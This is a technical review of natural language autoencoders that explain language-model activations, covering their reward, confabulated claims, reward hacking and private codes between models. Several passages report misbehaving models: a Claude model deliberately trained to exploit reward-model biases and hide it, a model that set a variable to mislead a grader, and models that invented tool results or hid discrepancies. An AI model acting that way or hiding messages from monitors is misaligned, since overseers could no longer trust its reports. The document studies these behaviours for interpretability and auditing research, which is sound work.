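‖h − ĥ‖² = 2 − 2 cos(h, ĥ)

The reward without the logarithm is therefore 0 for a perfect reconstruction, −2 for a vector at right angles, and −4 for one pointing the opposite way. This makes it a form of embedding similarity, with the reconstructor as the encoder. It resembles the CLIP reward for captions, except that the reconstructor keeps learning from the verbalizer's current explanations, while CLIP stayed fixed as the captioner trained.

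A toy example shows how much that can matter. In regression with squared error, the best prediction for a given text is the average of the activations paired with it. Suppose the verbalizer writes "formal chronicle" equally often for two activations, h₁ and h₂, which are at right angles. The reconstructor learns to predict a vector halfway between them. Its cosine with h₁ is 0.71, so writing "formal chronicle" for h₁ earns a reward of −0.59.

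Now suppose the verbalizer changes so that h₁ accounts for 90% of the cases in which it writes "formal chronicle". The reconstructor's best prediction moves most of the way to h₁, the cosine rises to 0.994, and the same text for the same activation receives a reward of −0.01.

This is partly an advantage, because the reconstructor can learn what the verbalizer's terms refer to and reward their precise use. But a word's effect on the score comes to depend on how the verbalizer has been using the word, which may differ from what it means to a human reader. Because the reconstructor is also learning, a rising reward can reflect better explanations, a better reconstructor, or both.

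### How much of the activation survives

Researchers usually report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / V

V is the average squared distance between the activations and their mean, which is the error from always guessing the mean. If V is 0.50 and the reconstruction error L is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70.

An FVE is lower than the corresponding cosine. An error of 0.15 between vectors of length 1 is a cosine of 0.925. But in this example, the mean activation has an average cosine of about 0.71 with the individual activations, because they share a large common component. FVE doesn't count reproducing that component as an improvement. A cosine of 0.80 would correspond to an FVE of 0.20 here.

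Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the warm start typically brings FVE to 0.3 or 0.4, and that reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps adds about the same amount to FVE. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors and raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. An NLA also generates about 500 tokens per activation, so applying it to every token of a transcript becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens.

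An FVE of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of an explanation is true. As Šekrst and Geld note, the measure compares vectors, not claims.

### Chalnev's smaller version

*Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (Chalnev, 2026) trained a verbalizer and a reconstructor for the middle layer of Qwen3-8B. The warm start used about 50,000 examples of LatentQA questions and nearby-token prediction, the same kinds of data used for Activation Oracles. Chalnev then ran 4,000 steps of GRPO with four explanations per activation and a KL penalty for drifting from the original Qwen model. The reward was the cosine between the activation and its reconstruction. Constants and scale in the reward don't affect GRPO's advantages, so the cosine gives the same advantages as Anthropic's squared error would without the logarithm.

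The reconstructions reached a cosine of about 0.8. To test whether the explanations were specific, Chalnev wrote one for each of 1,000 activations, reconstructed a vector from it, and checked which of the 1,000 activations was closest. The closest was the one being explained 95.7% of the time. Denamganaï ran a similar test on a released Anthropic NLA. In all 320 comparisons, an activation's own explanation led to a closer reconstruction than an explanation from another conversation.

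An explanation can pass such a test with its details wrong. In one word problem, Alice gives apples to Bob. The explanation of the activation at "She" described a girl called Sarah giving away marbles. The name and the objects are wrong, but describing a girl who gives away a number of objects could still be enough to tell this activation from 999 others. Chalnev sees the result mainly as confirmation that the round trip works.

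Chalnev also compared the explanations with linear probes, which are classifiers that take a weighted sum of an activation's entries, with weights learned from labeled examples. The probes answered yes-or-no questions from the activations, and GPT-5 answered the same questions by reading the explanations. The table shows the accuracy for activations at the final token.

| Task | Linear probe | Explanation |
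|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative tone | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Gender of the person in a biography | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Sports news or other news | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Past tense or not | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Singular or plural | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Language of the text | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The language result was no better than chance, apparently because the training text was all in English. A version trained on several languages reached 78.5%. The probes also had an unfair advantage because each was trained on labeled examples for its own question.

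The arithmetic test reveals more about the reward. Chalnev gave the target model problems such as "4 * 7 = " and had the verbalizer explain the activation just before the answer. When the answer had two digits, no explanation gave it correctly. The first digit appeared in 52% of explanations, but the explanations mostly named a few common numbers, such as 5, 10 and 12, regardless of the problem. A linear probe identified the first digit every time, so the activation contained information about the answer that explanations could leave out and still earn a good reward. In Chalnev's words, the reward is for the decoder to "say something that makes the model land in a similar state".

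### Do the explanations become more useful?

Anthropic trained NLAs on much larger models and found better evidence that explanations become more informative as the reward rises. On the five tasks used to test predictive usefulness, described earlier, results improved with FVE for all three Claude models, although some gains were small. However, FVE is a poor guide for comparing different models. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than the other two throughout, yet it did best on four of the five tasks.

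Reading the text would probably be enough for those tasks. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for facts that the target model, Qwen3-8B, could not report from the text. They chose the age of a blog's author, the period when a book was written, and the native language of an essay's writer. They removed texts that gave the answer away and asked Qwen each question in 32 wordings. For almost every wording, Qwen answered more accurately from the NLA's explanations than from the text.

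The verbalizer received only activations, so the activations must have contained relevant information. But Qwen may not have already drawn these conclusions. The descriptions for the warm start came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, and may have taught the verbalizer to make inferences that Qwen wouldn't make. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so NLAs may help on these questions only when the target model is weaker.

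Bazzani and Mossing also followed 12 training runs for 500 steps each. Every test result they tracked rose sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, the explanations kept getting better at revealing a secret word the target model was hiding and at naming a concept the researchers had added to its activations. But they got worse at indicating a book's period and at describing how the target model had solved a math problem, even as the reconstruction reward kept rising. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details more useful for reconstruction may have replaced details useful to an auditor.

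Two other results, on the author's age and on whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, hardly changed after the first 100 steps. The second depends on what the target model would have done without the hint. Bazzani and Mossing cite another study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behavior. The activation may not contain this information.

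Reinforcement learning also did not consistently improve results when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned their verbalizers to answer questions about activations. All the verbalizers did better than a model without NLA training, but the one given only the warm start sometimes beat those that had also gone through reinforcement learning.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested whether the released NLAs could describe vectors that no text had produced. They combined the activations for three words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and checked whether the explanation contained the expected fourth word, "queen". Across four target models and about 30,000 combinations per model, the expected word appeared in 80% to 87% of explanations, and the subtracted word almost never did. The rate was still 77% to 82% when they counted only cases where the activation for the third word alone never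 produced the expected word. This is good evidence that the verbalizers respond to the content of the vector and aren't just guessing at a familiar passage.

The NLAs did less well at identifying what fine-tuning had changed in three models trained on harmful advice. They averaged 2.67 out of 5, compared with 3.55 for the best method and 1.80 for an agent that could only question the models. Most explanations opened with a label for genre and format, and the language model that interpreted them treated that label as the main finding. The harmful topic was often mentioned only in passing.

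### Editing an explanation to change behavior

An NLA can also turn an edited explanation into a change in the target model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The explanation of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They then reconstructed a vector from each version of the explanation and added the difference, Δ, to the real activation:

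h → h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. When α was at least 0.5, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The word "mouse" was in the edited explanation, so the added vector might just have made the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Claude almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations produced a vector that increased odd answers more than a random vector did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captures what the model believes about the situation. However,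 the behavior was fragile, and they couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker interpretation, that the added vector may work like an extra sentence in the prompt saying that even numbers are penalized. The experiments show that the reconstructor can turn a change in wording into a vector with a fitting effect on the target model. They are weaker evidence that the original explanation was right, because the same edit might have worked even if the model hadn't been thinking about a rabbit or a reward. Making the same edit when the original claim was known to be false would help settle this.

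### Signs that a model suspects a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested. They picked 50 random tokens from each of Claude's responses and counted the transcript as showing awareness if a grader found a sign of it in the explanation for any of those tokens. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations.

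The researchers could not observe what Claude believed, so they changed conditions that should affect it:

- They compared tests with real use. Anthropic reports awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive behavior while coding and on 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations.
- They added a vector for evaluation awareness to Claude's activations, or subtracted it. On all six evaluations they tried, adding it raised the measured rate and subtracting it lowered the rate.
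- They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. The measured rate fell or stayed the same on all of them, although several of the differences were within the margin of error.

These results held even where Claude almost never mentioned being tested. The percentages mean little on their own, because one explanation out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If explanations were flagged independently, a rate of 16% would require only about one in 290 to show a sign of awareness. But ordinary conversations went through the same procedure, so the procedure alone doesn't explain the difference between them and the tests. The explanations reflect some difference in the activations, which could be a belief about being tested or, as Šekrst and Geld argue, a response to how artificial the prompt looks.

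### Auditing a model with a planted motive

The most practical test was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately misaligned. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. An auditing agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded if it discovered that the model had learned about these biases and was exploiting them.

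With an NLA but no access to the model's training data, the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without an NLA it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to show one of its odd habits, and the explanations then linked the habit to known biases of reward models. NLAs helped the agent identify the common cause of the odd habits, but didn't significantly increase the number it found.

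The researchers had some advantages that a real auditor would lack. They applied the NLA at a layer where an earlier study had found a feature related to reward-model bias, and NLAs trained at a later layer didn't mention reward models. They had also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from model internals, which they thought the previous grader had undervalued.

The verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights contained knowledge of the invented study. It may have detected a chocolate recipe in the activation and added the connection to reward models from its weights. The lead would still help an auditor, but the explanation would then describe something the activation didn't contain.

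## Why explanations with false claims still score well

In the audit of the misaligned Claude model, nobody could check whether the activation itself linked chocolate recipes to reward models. Researchers can check claims about the source text, though, and many of these are false. A claim that the text contradicts or doesn't support is a confabulation. False claims can make the reconstruction less accurate, but they usually reduce the verbalizer's reward only slightly.

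### How many claims are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the checkable claims in explanations from their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, compare each claim with the source text and note how specific it was. Haiku, which made some mistakes, found support for about 64% of the claims about themes, such as that the text concerned records of Korea's Joseon dynasty. It found support for 28% of the claims about entities, such as a figure named Jungjong, and 24% of the claims about details, such as supposed quotations.

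Most of the false claims were at least related to the text. For example, one explanation referred to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", the Korean title of the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty, when the text was about Korean historical records but didn't mention that source. Claims that recurred in the explanations of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read explanations for recurring themes and don't rely on single details.

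They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text hurt it more than deleting an unrelated false claim. These differences hold on average but are so noisy that the reconstructor is only a weak check on any particular claim.

An explanation can also avoid false claims by leaving out nearly everything. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, give the example of a text about the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards, which Carl Reiner hosted on March 9, 2002. "An award ceremony was held" is true but generic, yet it would do better on a count of false claims than a specific explanation with the wrong host or date.

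Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, therefore measured usefulness, truth and writing separately. The judge each time was the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but it saw different material for each measurement:

- To measure usefulness, it saw only the explanation and answered multiple-choice questions. These were about the source text, about which of ten passages came next, and about whether the target model would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification.
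- To measure support, it saw the explanation and the source text, split the explanation into single claims, and marked each as supported, contradicted or unsupported.
- To measure writing quality, it saw only the explanation and counted defects such as unfinished sentences, contradictions and repetition.

The table shows some of the results for NLAs that Anthropic released and NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained with the same method.

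| NLA | Questions about the text | Next passage | Claims contradicted or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, released | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B, released | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B, released | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, released | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained | 79.7% | 97.6% | 83.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B, retrained | 84.2% | 96.2% | 77.8% |
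| Apertus 8B, retrained | 77.5% | 96.0% | 81.3% |

An explanation can score well on the next-passage test even if most of its details are wrong, because the topic and the last few words are often enough to rule out nine unrelated passages. The last column counts anything the source text doesn't state or imply, even claims that may be right about the activation, such as the references to Russian in the language-switching case.

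Lek and colleagues also ran a stricter test of usefulness with pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". The judge answered a question about one text, first from that text's explanation and then from the explanation of the other text. The score is

separation = ln( p_own / p_other )

where each p is the probability that the judge gave to the correct answer. An explanation that mentions only the loan of a book scores 0, because the other text's explanation would be just as helpful. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, the score is about 1.1. During training the average rose from between 0.6 and 1.1, depending on the model, to between 1.2 and 2.4. Part of such a rise can come from the other text's explanation becoming more misleading, but it is still good evidence that the explanations came to contain more information about their own texts.

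### Whether training adds false claims

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in the Anthropic runs, but the share of contradicted or unsupported claims rose by up to 11 percentage points in the runs by Lek and colleagues. An initialization study they cite varied the warm start and found that claims became less plausible during training. With an ordinary warm start, the share of plausible claims from an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 21% to 7.6% by the end of reinforcement learning.

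The flat rate comes from NLAs for Claude models, while the increases come from open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The studies also used different judges and counted claims differently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered only claims that the judge could verify, while Lek and colleagues counted every claim without support in the text. In the initialization study, Claude Opus 4.8 gave partial credit for nearly correct claims and skipped claims it couldn't decide on.

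These choices greatly affect the measured share of false claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports that about 75% of claims were false for what appears to be the same released Qwen NLA that scored 92.6% in the table. That gap is wider than the largest increase Lek and colleagues saw during training. But differences between judges can't explain a change within a run that one judge graded throughout, so the increases in the small models are probably real.

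They may be less dramatic than the headline result suggests. Lek and colleagues report correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 between FVE and a "confabulation index", which also includes writing defects:

index = ½ × (R / R₀ + D / D₀)

R is the share of contradicted or unsupported claims, D is the number of writing defects per explanation, and R₀ and D₀ are their values after the warm start. Suppose R rises from 73% to 84% and D from 0.7 to 1.6, about the size of the changes they found. The index then rises from 1 to 1.72, and nearly nine-tenths of that increase comes from the writing defects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw the writing decline steadily, so there is no disagreement about that part.

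Some of the increase in false claims could also come from explanations becoming more specific. Suppose claims about themes fall from half of all claims after the warm start to a quarter at the end of training, and the rest are about details. With the accuracy rates for the Opus 4.6 NLA, the share of false claims would rise from 56% to 66%, even though the verbalizer had become no worse at either kind. The rising separation scores make this plausible, but nobody has tested it by following claims of equal specificity through training.

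Neither group found that training reduced false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had thought it might, given that true claims help the reconstruction more.

### Starting from false descriptions

The initialization study tested the warm start by changing what Claude wrote for it. In one run, every description ended with a sentence based on the Roman senator Cato's call to destroy Carthage. The verbalizer learned to copy the sentence, but reinforcement learning removed it from every explanation within 100 steps. In another run, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of the explanations still mentioned the city.

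Training with this reward can remove sentences that appear in every explanation, because they give the reconstructor no information about which activation is being explained and use up part of the 150-token limit.

In a third run, Claude wrote descriptions that were related to the text but false. For an advertisement for a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, it wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. After supervised training, the reconstructor's FVE was only 0.33 with these descriptions, compared with 0.61 with ordinary ones. After reinforcement learning, the gap had almost disappeared.

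| Warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary descriptions | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

So an NLA can reconstruct activations almost as well when nearly all of its claims are false. Unlike the sentence about Carthage, the false claims vary with the source text, so a reconstructor can learn what they indicate. For example, a false claim about Portuguese fishing villages still suggests that the text is about a traditional craft.

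Claude also almost always quoted the end of the text correctly in its false descriptions, even when it invented everything else. This matters because reconstruction depends mostly on the final part of an explanation. When the warm start used only the last paragraph of each ordinary description, FVE still reached 0.67.

This experiment used only one small target model and a small training set. That model's ordinary NLA made true claims much less often than the NLA for Opus 4.6, yet the Opus NLA had a lower FVE, at 0.61.

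### Why a wrong detail costs so little

Deleting a claim removes both its topic and its details. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* isolates the details by "flipping" claims, which means replacing a specific claim with a false alternative and leaving the rest of the explanation alone. The audit covered 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. It measured reconstruction on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

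r = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

The floor is the average cosine similarity between reconstructions and mismatched activations. A claim counts as grounded if flipping it lowers r by more than a set threshold, whether or not the claim is true.

The explanations had an average r of 0.84, but only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05 (95% interval: 1.5% to 2.9%). At a threshold of 0.02, 4.2% were grounded, and at 0.10, 1.6% were.

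One model used to flip claims often rewrote the surrounding text as well, which made about seven times as many claims look grounded. The final audit used a different model, whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time.

The 2% is a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control experiment, the reconstruction score recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Dividing 2.1% by 0.28 gives a rough corrected figure of 7.5%, which suggests that most specific claims would still be ungrounded under a better test.

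Other changes to the text reveal what the reconstructor does use.

| Change to the explanation | Share of r that remained |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Function words masked | 85% |
| Synonyms substituted | 83% |
| Words shuffled | 37% |
| Content words masked | 4% |

The general meaning of the content words is essential, but their exact form matters much less. Accuracy alone isn't enough for a high score. When the reconstructor received the source text itself instead of an explanation, r was only 0.27, partly because it had trained on text written like explanations.

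An invented example shows how the deletion and flip tests fit together. Suppose an activation of length 1 encodes a reference to King Jungjong:

h = √0.9 · k + √0.1 · j

The vector k is the part of the activation shared by all references to Joseon kings, and j is the part specific to Jungjong. If the explanation names another king, Sejong, the reconstructor produces the same k but a different specific part, which is orthogonal to j. If the explanation mentions no king, the reconstructor's prediction has a cosine similarity of 0.60 with the activation.

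| Explanation | Cosine | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A formal chronicle | 0.60 | −0.80 |
| A formal chronicle about King Sejong | 0.90 | −0.20 |
| A formal chronicle about a Joseon king | 0.95 | −0.10 |
| A formal chronicle about King Jungjong | 1.00 | 0 |

Deleting the correct name lowers the score by 0.80 and deleting the false one lowers it by 0.60, the same order that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found. But replacing the correct name with the false one lowers the score by only 0.20. True claims can therefore help reconstruction considerably even when most swaps between true and false claims make little difference.

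The false explanation also scores much higher than the accurate one that leaves out the king. An explanation that mentions a Joseon king without naming him scores only 0.10 higher than one with the wrong name, so the reward for admitting uncertainty is small here. Even that advantage can disappear, because the reconstructor keeps learning. If the verbalizer writes "Sejong" for every Joseon king, the reconstructor learns to treat the name as "some Joseon king", and the false name scores as high as the vague description.

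One source text states that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. An explanation from one of the Qwen NLAs gives Hart's real name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell, all in one passage. All three are wrong, but they are plausible full names, and two of the surnames resemble Grizzell. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewriting explanations to remove contradictions lowered FVE substantially, so several incompatible guesses may help a reconstructor more than a single guess would.

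False text that is off topic does make the reconstruction worse. *some observations about nla explanations* found that replacing a paragraph with one from a randomly chosen explanation consistently gave a worse reconstruction than removing the paragraph.

### True information that earns nothing

Adding true information to an explanation can also leave the reward unchanged. Lek and colleagues prove this for a reconstructor that makes the best possible prediction from each explanation. For an activation h and a prediction u, both of length 1, the squared error is 2 − 2(u · h), as in the earlier cosine formula.

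The verbalizer may write the same explanation for many activations, but the reconstructor can make only one prediction from it. If μ is the mean of those activations, the average loss is 2 − 2(u · μ). The best prediction points in the same direction as μ, which makes u · μ equal to the length of μ:

lowest average loss = 2 − 2‖μ‖

The loss depends only on the mean of the activations that fit the explanation. An explanation can rule out many possible activations without lowering the loss if the mean stays the same.

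Their example has four equally likely activations, which point right, left, up and down. The actual one points right.

| Explanation | Possible activations | Mean | Lowest average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All four | (0, 0) | 2 |
| Horizontal | Right, left | (0, 0) | 2 |
| Right or up | Right, up | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.59 |
| Right | Right | (1, 0) | 0 |

"Horizontal" is true and rules out half of the possibilities, as "right or up" does. But left and right cancel out, so "horizontal" scores no higher than saying nothing.

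This also means the reward can fail to favor an honest explanation over a guess. Suppose a verbalizer can detect that the activation is horizontal but not which way it points. If it writes "horizontal", the average loss is 2. If it guesses "right" and the reconstructor takes the guess literally, the loss is 0 when the guess is correct and 4 when it is wrong, which also averages 2.

The problem remains even though real activations have a nonzero mean, because the large component they share is the same with and without the explanation. But exact cancellation is a special case, and Lek and colleagues don't measure how often anything close to it occurs. The problem also doesn't arise when a verbalizer can tell right from left, because it can write "right" and earn the full reward. The proof is better at explaining why useful but incomplete information goes missing than why so many claims are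 false. Still, false claims increased less when Lek and colleagues trained with a reward designed to credit such information.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests the wrong thing even when an explanation gets every fact about the text right. In their example, an explanation claims that the activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim to identify the activation. If so, deleting the second claim would leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as much as the new wording changed the reconstruction.

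They accept that a claim about the activation's role can affect the reconstruction, as it did when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty". But they argue that such a claim raises the score by moving the vector closer, whether or not it is true. They interpret the deletion results the same way, because a score would favor false claims that are closer to the topic if it measured distance, but not if it measured truth. The deleted claims were all about the source text, so the experiment didn't test any claims about what the model was doing.

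An intervention can test such claims. Šekrst and Geld cite an earlier experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a feature for Texas that became active before the answer "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the feature had played some other role, the answer should not have changed this way.

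Denamganaï makes a similar argument by comparing two games. In training, a listener rebuilds an activation from a message, while in oversight it has to decide which of several accounts of the activation is true. The listener never compares a true account with a false one during training, so there is no reason to expect the explanations to help it tell them apart.

In Denamganaï's test with explanations from different conversations, described earlier, the reconstructor served as the listener and the right explanation always won. For a harder test, Denamganaï had a language model change a single claim in the explanation, such as from "trademark" to "copyright", which left at least 96% of the words unchanged. Across 35 conversations, the original won only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

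This experiment assumes that the original explanation is true, which makes it weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that only a quarter of the original claims were true, and that the reconstructor always picked a true claim over a false one but chose at random between two false ones. The original would win 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with a reconstructor that always picks true claims over false ones but is rarely given a true one. The flip audit doesn't depend on this assumption, so it is better evidence that single details have little effect.

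The explanations have been useful, which is the best reply to Šekrst and Geld. In one test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's explanations suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output, supported this account.

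Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it invented a result without admitting it. Some explanations of activations from the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggests that the model represented the records as fake. These phrases could also mean that the model represented the whole task as artificial, and reconstruction can't distinguish between these possibilities.

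Such results make NLAs a valuable source of leads, and false details do limited harm when an auditor can check a lead in another way. Šekrst and Geld answer that the advice to check is "sound exactly where it is least needed". Auditors most want to use NLAs to find hidden motives, which they often can't test independently. When an early Claude Mythos model used a forbidden macro and set a variable stating that it hadn't, the explanations described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader. An auditor can confirm from the code that the statement was false, but the intention behind it is harder to verify.

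There is still some reason to take an explanation's words at face value. Both halves of an NLA start as language models already trained on English, and the KL penalty discourages unusual wording, so using words in their ordinary sense is probably the easiest way to convey information. The paraphrase results are consistent with this. The word "penalty" in an explanation therefore likely has something to do with penalties, but that doesn't establish what role the activation plays in the model's behavior.

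### Which failures are reward hacking

A false claim that doesn't affect the reconstruction earns no reward, so it isn't reward hacking. Most of the specific claims in the flip audit seem to be of this kind, and *Train the Model, Not the Reader* attributes false specific claims mainly to content missing from the activation. After correcting for chance, linear probes on single activations recovered specific facts with only about 6% accuracy, compared with about 18% for the general topic.

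It makes sense that an activation would lack many details of the text, because a language model can retrieve a name from earlier tokens and doesn't have to copy every name into every later activation. The researcher also looked for the correct versions of 316 false claims among the model's 50 most likely next tokens, as read from its internal state at different layers. The correct word was there for 0.6% of the claims at the layer the NLA used and for 10.1% at a layer near the end. Some details therefore become readable only at later layers, and most never did in this test. A more powerful method than a linear probe might find more, but if a detail is absent from the activation, a reward can at best train the verbalizer not to guess it.

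The verbalizer earns reward for false claims that help the reconstruction, and the deletion results indicate that false claims related to the topic help on average. If the score is meant to measure accuracy, reinforcing these claims is reward hacking, though a mild form when the claim is right about the topic and wrong only in its details. The NLA that started from false descriptions is a stronger case, because its reconstruction became nearly as good as the ordinary NLA's while more than 99% of its claims remained implausible. The same run was a success if the score is meant to measure only how much information survives.

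The rise in false claims in ordinary runs probably has more than one cause. Some of the added claims may be unrewarded guesses about missing details, and others may be wrong names that still help the reconstructor get closer to its target. Flipping the claims at several points in training would help separate the two kinds, since only rewarded false claims should become more grounded as their number grows.

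Writing quality declines mostly as a side effect, because the reconstruction score was never meant to measure it. The clearest case of reward hacking would be a false claim whose exact wording the reconstruction depends on, especially if that wording has become a code that only one reconstructor can interpret.

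## When an explainer and its scorer develop a private code

A reconstructor learns what words indicate from its own verbalizer's explanations, so training can start to reward a phrase for conveying something other than its ordinary meaning. The phrase is then a private code, which is false or meaningless wording that one particular reconstructor can recover information from. A person reading the explanation still takes the words in their ordinary sense.

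Denamganaï compares the two models to players in a signalling game, an idea from the philosopher David Lewis. One player sees something and sends a signal, the other acts on it, and both win if the action fits what the first player saw. The signal means whatever the players have come to use it for. A verbalizer learns to signal to the reconstructor, but its explanations are meant for people, who took no part in the training.

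### How "Anna" could come to mean red

Suppose a target model processes sales records, half for red items and half for blue ones. The activation encodes the color, with one unit vector for red and an orthogonal one for blue, but not the buyer's name. During the warm start, however, the verbalizer learned to name a buyer and leave out the color, so it writes either "the buyer was Anna" or "the buyer was Ben".

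By chance, it writes "Anna" for 55% of the red items and 45% of the blue ones. The reconstructor's best prediction is then slightly closer to red for "Anna" and slightly closer to blue for "Ben". For a red item, writing "Anna" now gets a higher reward than writing "Ben", so training makes "Anna" more likely, and the reconstructor's predictions for the two names move further apart. The table shows the rewards for a red item as this continues, assuming "Ben" becomes tied to blue at the same rate as "Anna" becomes tied to red.

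| Red items described with "Anna" | Reward for "Anna" | Reward for "Ben" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| 55% | −0.45 | −0.73 |
| 90% | −0.01 | −1.78 |
| 100% | 0 | −2.00 |

In the end, the reconstructor recovers the color perfectly from a sentence that names a buyer, regardless of who the buyer actually was. The sentence is fluent and on topic but often false. It still counts as grounded, because changing "Anna" to "Ben" would change the reconstruction from red to blue. The KL penalty does little to prevent this, because the probability of "Anna" for a red item has only doubled.

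"The item was red" would have scored just as well. If the verbalizer had been writing that all along, the name would have added no information. Private codes are therefore most likely to develop when the activation holds information that the verbalizer doesn't state plainly and some of the wording is free to vary.

### Hidden signals in generated maps

An early case came from images. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, studied a method for converting one kind of picture into another. (Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.) They used about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turned photographs into maps, and another, G, turned maps into photographs. Training pushed both to produce realistic pictures, and also to make a round trip restore the original, by minimizing

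‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

where x is a photograph and y is a map.

One photograph had black dots on a white roof. The generated map showed only solid gray there, yet the dots reappeared perfectly in the reconstructed photograph. When the researchers amplified the map's contrast, they found a fine pattern in areas that had looked blank. Adding random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 to the map, too faint to see, was enough to do nearly the maximum damage to the reconstruction. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction.

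A map alone can't determine one particular photograph, because many photographs with different roof colors and trees fit the same map. The hidden pattern supplied the missing details, and both networks contributed to it. Chu and colleagues could make G produce almost any photograph they wanted by adding a faint signal to an arbitrary map. The signal they needed became weaker as training went on, so G was becoming more sensitive to hidden information while F was learning to hide it.

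An NLA has the same basic design, with an explanation in place of the map. Words can't vary as imperceptibly as pixels, so a code in ordinary text has to use visible choices, such as which name to mention. Such a code is probably also harder to learn, because a verbalizer gets only a reward for the whole text, while F received gradients showing how each pixel should change.

### Codes in ordinary English

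Pairs of language models have nevertheless developed such codes. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, chained two small translation models, one from French to English and one from English to German, and trained them together to produce the right German. The BLEU score of the German rose from 16.3 to 24.5, but the score of the intermediate English fell from 27.2 to 12.4. In one run, the first model used "punk" for "child", and the second translated "punk" as "Kind", German for "child". This happened in 15 of the 35 test sentences whose reference contained "child", although nothing in the training data linked the two words.

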